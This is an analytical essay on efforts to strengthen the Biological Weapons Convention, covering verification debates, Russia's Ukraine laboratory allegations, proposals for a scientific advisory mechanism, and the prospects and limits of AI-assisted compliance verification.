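The Ninth Review Conference gave Revill a forum for these ideas at the end of 2022, when it set up the Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the Convention. Compliance and verification were on the agenda for the first time in two decades. Revill wrote a primer, *Verifying the BWC* (2023), for delegates new to the subject. The group spent three days on verification in December 2023.

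In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Revill (2024) described where governments stood after those three days. They disagreed about what verification was for and what it should cover. Russia and China were among those that indicated support for some kind of routine industry inspection, while the United States was among those that doubted it would be worth much. Several states wanted a clearer definition of a biological weapon, perhaps with a list of agents to guide inspectors, like the one in the chemical treaty. Revill thought such a list was possible but would be slow to negotiate and would not cover new agents.

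These positions are partly a reversal. China resisted strong verification in the 1990s, and Dando and Whitby remark that some states that seemed to be stalling then have since become avid advocates. A government can support inspections with little risk if it expects the United States to block them, so the statements are weak evidence of what Russia or China would accept in their own laboratories.

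Revill then set out the scale of the task:

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.1 million, whole budget, 2023 | more than $32 million on verification and inspections, 2022 | more than $166 million allocated to verification |
| Inspections | none | 241 a year before the pandemic | 2,975 verification missions in 2022 |

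In 2022, about 17,000 institutions published papers on biology, broadly defined. At the OPCW's pace of inspection, inspectors would need about 70 years to visit each one once.

Routine inspection would be more feasible than that comparison suggests, because no serious proposal would cover every institution that publishes a biology paper. The 2001 draft would have required declarations only from certain kinds of site. According to Dando and Whitby, these included biodefence programmes, maximum-containment laboratories, large production plants and sites doing particular work with listed agents. At least the first two groups are small. Revill and his co-authors had cited an estimate of nearly 60 maximum-containment laboratories in operation, under construction or planned. The figure of 17,000 is more useful for estimating how many places could hide prohibited work than how many an inspectorate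 would visit.

Revill remained open to inspections and suggested that a geographically mixed group of interested states run trial inspections and report the results to the Working Group, as states had done before they agreed the chemical treaty. He also urged care with the pharmaceutical industry, parts of which had opposed the protocol. He wrote that no affordable system could guarantee detection, but that an imperfect one could still make it better for a state to take part than to stay out.

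### The case for a binding protocol

Many states still want a legally binding treaty text, especially those in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Dando and Whitby argue that any effective system will have to consider declarations, visits and inspections modelled on the chemical treaty. They believe the world lost twenty years because of the failure of 2001.

They say that the protocol was meant to produce enough reliable information, over time, for states to gain confidence in one another, and that critics were wrong to judge it by whether it could prove that a country had no weapons. Without the protocol, governments have to rely on press reports and intelligence estimates, which tend to be based on worst-case assumptions. Dando and Whitby quote John Gee, then deputy head of the OPCW, who said that declarations under the chemical treaty had "answered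 a lot of questions".

They also have a good answer to the claim that the traditional approach could never work for biology. In July 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in calling for those same elements: declarations, visits, investigations and a small permanent organisation. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, admitted in 2010 that the protocol had never been a priority for senior US officials. American agencies had criticised other countries' proposals without trying to design something better.

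Revill and colleagues reply that support for a protocol had become almost an "article of faith". The 2001 text was still some way from agreement when the talks collapsed. Its drafters had designed it mainly to catch large, secret state programmes making weapons for military use, and paid little attention to terrorism or small covert attacks. Revill and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether the protocol would have raised confidence much even then. They also say their package would keep many of its core components.

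The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Dando and Whitby concede that rapid strengthening is unlikely at present, and Revill has never objected to a binding agreement if states can get one. They disagree about whether small steps lead to a stronger system or take its place. The record since 2001 is a problem for Revill's position, because states spent most of those years taking small steps, and his own thesis found the early results cautious. He can fairly answer that states avoided compliance, so nobody has tried his approach. But they avoided it because it was the hardest subject to agree on, and it would be just as hard to agree on in small steps.

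If reporting were legally binding, it would also be a violation to withhold reports, as many states now do with the confidence-building measures. But Revill has so far been right about feasibility. He wrote in 2017 that a protocol was out of reach, and no negotiation on one has begun since.

### Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022 states tested the Convention's existing procedures on an accusation by Russia. Around the time of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia alleged that Ukrainian laboratories were doing military biological work with US Defense Department support, in violation of Articles I and IV. Ukraine and the United States denied it. Revill and colleagues, who were finishing their report that spring, noted that most observers thought Russia had made up the charges afterwards to justify the invasion. They added that, whether or not the charges were true,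 the episode showed the value of having procedures that work for clarifying such claims.

Russia then used both of the Convention's procedures. It called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, held in Geneva in September. Russia presented its material, and the United States and Ukraine answered. The participants had no investigators to send and no agreed way of weighing the evidence, so they reached no common conclusion. In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI, the first time any state had done so, and proposed a commission of Council members to investigate. The proposal failed on 2 November, with two of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

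Russia later put its questions to the Working Group as well. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United States considered the consultation "completed and closed". Russia was still repeating the allegations in 2024, in what SIPRI calls a disinformation campaign.

Under the 2022 report's proposals, states would have agreed beforehand how to handle a consultation. A complaint would have gone through stages of clarification and checking, possibly including an investigation, before it reached the Council. As a start, members could have made a political commitment to accept investigators whenever somebody accused them. Ukraine might then have received a team of experts from several regions, using methods that Russia itself had approved and laboratories tested in advance.

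This probably would not have ended the dispute. Inspectors would have been working in a country under attack, and Russia could have rejected their findings, much as it rejected the evidence on Syria. If inspections were easy to trigger, an aggressor could also demand access to its victim's laboratories. Revill and colleagues recognised that triggers, access and confidentiality would be hard to negotiate, and that members of the Convention have little say over what the Security Council does. A permanent member could still veto any Council action against itself.

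An independent report would more likely have helped the ten countries that abstained, which had competing statements from governments at odds over a war and no neutral finding to consult. It might not have changed Moscow's position, but it would have made the allegations harder to sustain elsewhere.

Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, count the Russian charges among the events that brought states back to discussing verification, an effect Russia probably did not intend.

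### The Working Group in late 2026

In early 2024 Revill counted only seven days set aside for compliance and verification up to the end of 2025. He thought this was too little time to design a system, but perhaps enough for what the chairman called a "roadmap". Before the meetings of December 2024, UNIDIR (2024) published four experts' views on what verification should be for, because states still needed a shared understanding of its scope and purpose. Revill also wrote a book chapter on the group in 2025.

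The group was still negotiating in 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes its second-to-last session, in August. Delegates had seven subjects to cover in their final report, including verification, and only five negotiating days left. They did better once they moved into smaller groups, and made measurable progress on a proposed scientific advisory mechanism. They remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. This was the same dispute between access and security that had complicated the protocol talks.

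People want the Convention to cover a growing range of threats. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a November article for UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) argued that new measures must also address attacks on agriculture and materials, as well as risks involving AI.

The group was meeting again in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that day that the Convention still provided no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported. Any recommendations will go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, where a single country can block them.

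## Scientific advice and artificial intelligence under the Convention

New technology does not easily fall outside the Convention. Article I covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a toxin designed with AI for a hostile purpose is as illegal as weaponised anthrax. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), concludes that this definition will hold up as science changes, and that the Convention's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving intent. On that view, members might not seem to need to follow the science.

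The measures that put the Convention's ban into practice are much more specific than the ban itself. Export controls apply to particular materials and equipment, and companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders against lists of dangerous agents. UNDEF's *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado sobre armas*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that an Argentine defence university reposted without a byline, gives the example of cloud labs, where customers run experiments remotely on robots. Countries may have to amend their laws to cover these labs. AI design tools are even harder to control, since a user could find a harmful protein with free software and never receive a controlled item.

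The lists of agents that some states want for verification would also go out of date. In 2023 Russia called the wording of Article I ambiguous and proposed using the lists from the 1990s protocol talks. Revill (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, saw a clear logic in such lists but recalled the objections to them. If states adopted such a list, they would need a regular way of learning when to change it.

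### The Sussex studies

The Convention's members review science and technology to consider what scientific advances mean for the treaty. Until 2011 they did this mainly at review conferences, about every five years. Revill began working on science and technology review soon after he arrived at Sussex, with Caitríona McLeish, Kai Ilchmann and Paul Nightingale. They measured trends in scientific publications, carried out case studies, and used interviews and questionnaires.

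According to the University of Sussex, they found that states underused the review process and that it relied on outdated models of how science and technology change. The second fault presumably relates to Revill's argument about tacit knowledge. Reviewers who assume that a published discovery can be put to use immediately will worry about the wrong papers.

The team developed several alternative review procedures and compared their strengths and weaknesses in short briefing papers for officials. They also presented this work at the UN during the preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference, where a senior Indian diplomat called the project a "model means of engaging policy makers". On the weekend before the conference opened in December 2011, Revill and McLeish continued the work with a paper on the reviews, whose title began "So you want to do 'something'", for a Pugwash workshop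 in Geneva.

The conference made science review a yearly item. Sussex says that the change built "in part" on the team's options. That seems fair, since US government papers for the Convention had cited the research, but many others were working on the same subject. Revill himself had helped write the US National Academies' summary of a four-day international workshop on scientific trends relevant to the Convention, held in Beijing in 2010.

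Reviewing science every year dealt with the timing but left open who would assess it. The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) illustrates the problem. By then science had its own yearly meeting, held that year on 31 July and 2 August, which produced a factual report of the deliberations. Delegates could hear about gene editing and discuss it, but no body of experts was responsible for telling them how concerned they should be.

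### A standing source of advice

At UNIDIR in 2020, Revill wrote a report with Kelsey Lane Warmbrod and Nancy Connell on advances in the life sciences and their implications for biosecurity and arms control. He and Connell had worked together in 2014 on a workshop for the Convention's experts about how microbes cause disease. The 2020 report is on the reading list of a course on the Convention from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). UNIDIR followed the report in June 2021 with a study of possible review mechanisms.

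The timing of the Ninth Review Conference shows why reviewing science every five years is too slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the delegates were meeting in late 2022, and the next review conference is not until 2027. The Ninth did agree to begin developing a standing review process, and gave the task to the Working Group.

Scientists then used a simulation in Trieste to try out what an advisory body might do, as the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) describes. Participants considered how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation, first together and then in two smaller groups. They informally endorsed a report of the exercise but did not attempt any recommendations, which are the hardest part because governments would start to object at that stage.

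At a meeting in December 2024, Russia blocked agreement on the mechanism and on a companion mechanism for international cooperation, according to an article reposted by Portside. Leonardo Bencini, Italy's chief negotiator, told the meeting that if someone used a biological weapon the next day, "we would be caught completely unprepared".

The design under negotiation in 2026 combines an open-ended body, which any member state could join, with a smaller committee that would do the focused technical work and report. UNIDIR (2026) describes a discussion of this design that it organised with the Convention's support unit in Geneva in August. Speakers looked at how other boards work. The board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 25 members, who serve rotating terms in a personal capacity. People with experience of such boards thought that recording members'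 disagreements openly can be more useful than hiding them behind agreed wording. The speakers wanted the Convention's mechanism to remain strictly advisory.

The hybrid is a sensible compromise, because a small body of experts would seem exclusive to many countries, and one open to all would struggle to write anything technical. A lot depends on whether the committee can publish its findings as written. If the larger body had to approve each report by consensus, a single state could block a scientific finding as easily as it can now block a diplomatic decision.

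The Convention still had no such mechanism in December 2026. The Brussels Times reported that António Guterres told the Working Group on 7 December that the Convention's gaps included the lack of a permanent body to assess scientific developments.

Meanwhile UNIDIR and the support unit have been briefing diplomats themselves. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* brings scientists and diplomats together to help the Working Group and prepare for a more structured review. Two of the online sessions dealt with AI:

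- UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), held on 26 November, was about AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms. The speakers came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND Europe, SynBio Africa and University College Cork.
- UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), held on 5 February, was about general-purpose AI. It included speakers from the EU's AI Office and Concordia AI, and asked how countries could manage the risks without obstructing peaceful biology.

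Revill was not a listed speaker at either session, so the sessions are evidence of his institute's work but not of his own opinions. A briefing also has a narrower role than an advisory body. Its panel can explain to diplomats what a design tool does, but it has no mandate from member states to agree on an assessment or follow it up the next year.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001. Jean Pascal Zanders noted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no accompanying plan.

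Revill replied within two weeks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with "How AI can—and cannot—improve verification of the Biological Weapons Convention", which warned that the plan would face several technical and political challenges. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London agreed completely with what she called his bottom line, that technology can enable verification but cannot replace political cooperation and a lasting commitment to the ban (Lentzos, 2025).

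Zanders counts Revill among a few commentators who took up the idea cautiously and outlined how AI might support verification, or help states submit and analyse their confidence-building measures. This fits his earlier work. He had been saying since 2022 that better tools justified a new technical study of verification, and in his 2024 *Bulletin* article he pointed to a gap between what is technically possible and what states are prepared to consider.

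Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains in more detail what such a system could do. It could read the yearly reports in every language, point out omissions or contradictions, and compare the reports with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchases. If a laboratory that normally publishes a lot suddenly stopped publishing, or began buying equipment for work with dangerous pathogens, the system would flag it for a human analyst to review. A government could then raise the resulting lead in a consultation under Article V.

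All of this happens off-site, which is a large part of the appeal, because an AI system can read public documents without anyone needing access to a facility. Revill's 2025 chapter recalls an old worry that inspections "could not possibly be effective without also being extraordinarily intrusive".

But it needs data, and the data are poor. According to the Georgetown article, 113 states submitted confidence-building measures in the period covered by the support unit's 2025 report, and 74 of them did not make their reports public. A system limited to public sources would therefore examine the most open states most closely. A system run on behalf of the members could perhaps use the closed reports as well, but about two in five members submitted nothing.

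False alarms are another difficulty. Revill puts the number of institutions publishing on biology at about 17,000. Suppose that one of them is secretly making weapons, and that a system catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of the system's 171 alarms, 170 would be false. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would leave 17 false alarms, which a small staff could handle, so better models would help considerably. But somebody would still have to find out which alarm was the true one, and a consultation may fail to settle the matter, as happened over the laboratories in Ukraine.

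Revill's 2025 chapter shows the political limits most clearly. He thought states had become clearer about verification between the meetings of December 2023 and December 2024, but they still wanted different things from it. France and four co-sponsors listed building confidence, reducing distrust and deterring violations as aims. Switzerland defined verification as collecting and assessing data to reach an informed judgement about Article I, the ban itself. Germany thought Articles II and III were relevant too, as was Article IV, which concerns national laws.

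Each of these would require a different system. The Swiss definition calls for one that looks for signs of weapons work, while the German one would also have to judge whether a country's criminal code is adequate. A system meant to reduce distrust might be a bad idea if it produced accusations that nobody could settle. A more capable model would not help states choose between these aims, which seems the strongest reason to accept Revill's conclusion even though AI has kept improving since he wrote it.

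### The more hopeful answer

People more enthusiastic about AI mostly accept these limits. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, set out six competencies an AI verification system would need, but they too say it cannot replace human judgement on whether a state has complied. According to a March 2026 SIPRI report, AI could have practical uses in laboratory oversight, export controls and national reporting, depending on how states handle questions such as data integrity and fair access to the technology.

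In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment argued that experts were wasting a political opportunity by picking at the technical details (Fluegel, 2025). The United States had resisted verification for decades, and now its president was asking for it. Russia had called the proposal "brilliant". Fluegel wanted diplomats to respond at their December meeting, before the United States lost interest, and then to find projects that suited everyone. For example, the United States could supply AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for preparing their yearly reports. This would help it meet its obligations under Article X and promote American technology.

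This is close to Revill's own "muddling through", in which governments agree on a step without agreeing on the reason for it. It was unclear whether the administration meant to follow up, and the December meetings were discouraging. The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime side event on 15 December. He suggested that AI could improve the confidence-building measures, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and help screen DNA orders. According to Zanders, DiNanno mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI, and the speakers avoided a question about how to keep people's confidence in an AI-assisted system.

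Russia's praise also meant little. That same day, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, so the meeting lasted one day instead of the planned three. Fluegel was right that the speech marked a change in what an American president was willing to say, but Revill's emphasis on political cooperation better describes what happened next.

Small trials can go ahead without a broad agreement. NTI welcomed the American proposal and said it was pursuing its own pilot. The Georgetown article suggests a voluntary one-year trial using submitted reports and public data, with a right of reply for any state the system flags. Revill's 2025 chapter again calls for trials of on-site visits, which would also show what a useful system would cost.

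AI may help with those visits. At the August 2026 meetings, UNIDIR heard about VERIBIO, an early-stage project at two universities in Hamburg. Its researchers are training an AI model to recognise the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process, so that it can detect when someone swaps in a strain that makes something harmful. They aim to monitor the process without revealing a company's confidential details. Commercial secrecy was one of the American objections in 2001, so the method would be useful if it worked in a real factory.

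A trial also has to test whether AI can detect signs of a weapons programme. The Georgetown article would judge its pilot by whether reports become more complete, how many queries get resolved, how many states take part and how they rate it. Those are worthwhile improvements, but honest states could achieve them all without changing what a dishonest state does. VERTIC, a verification research group in London, and King's College London mapped the routes by which a state might build a biological weapon, listed the signs that each step would leave, and found that the existing confidence-building measures missed some of them. Researchers could run a tougher test by planting those signs in a realistic set of data, then checking whether an AI system finds them and how many innocent laboratories it flags.
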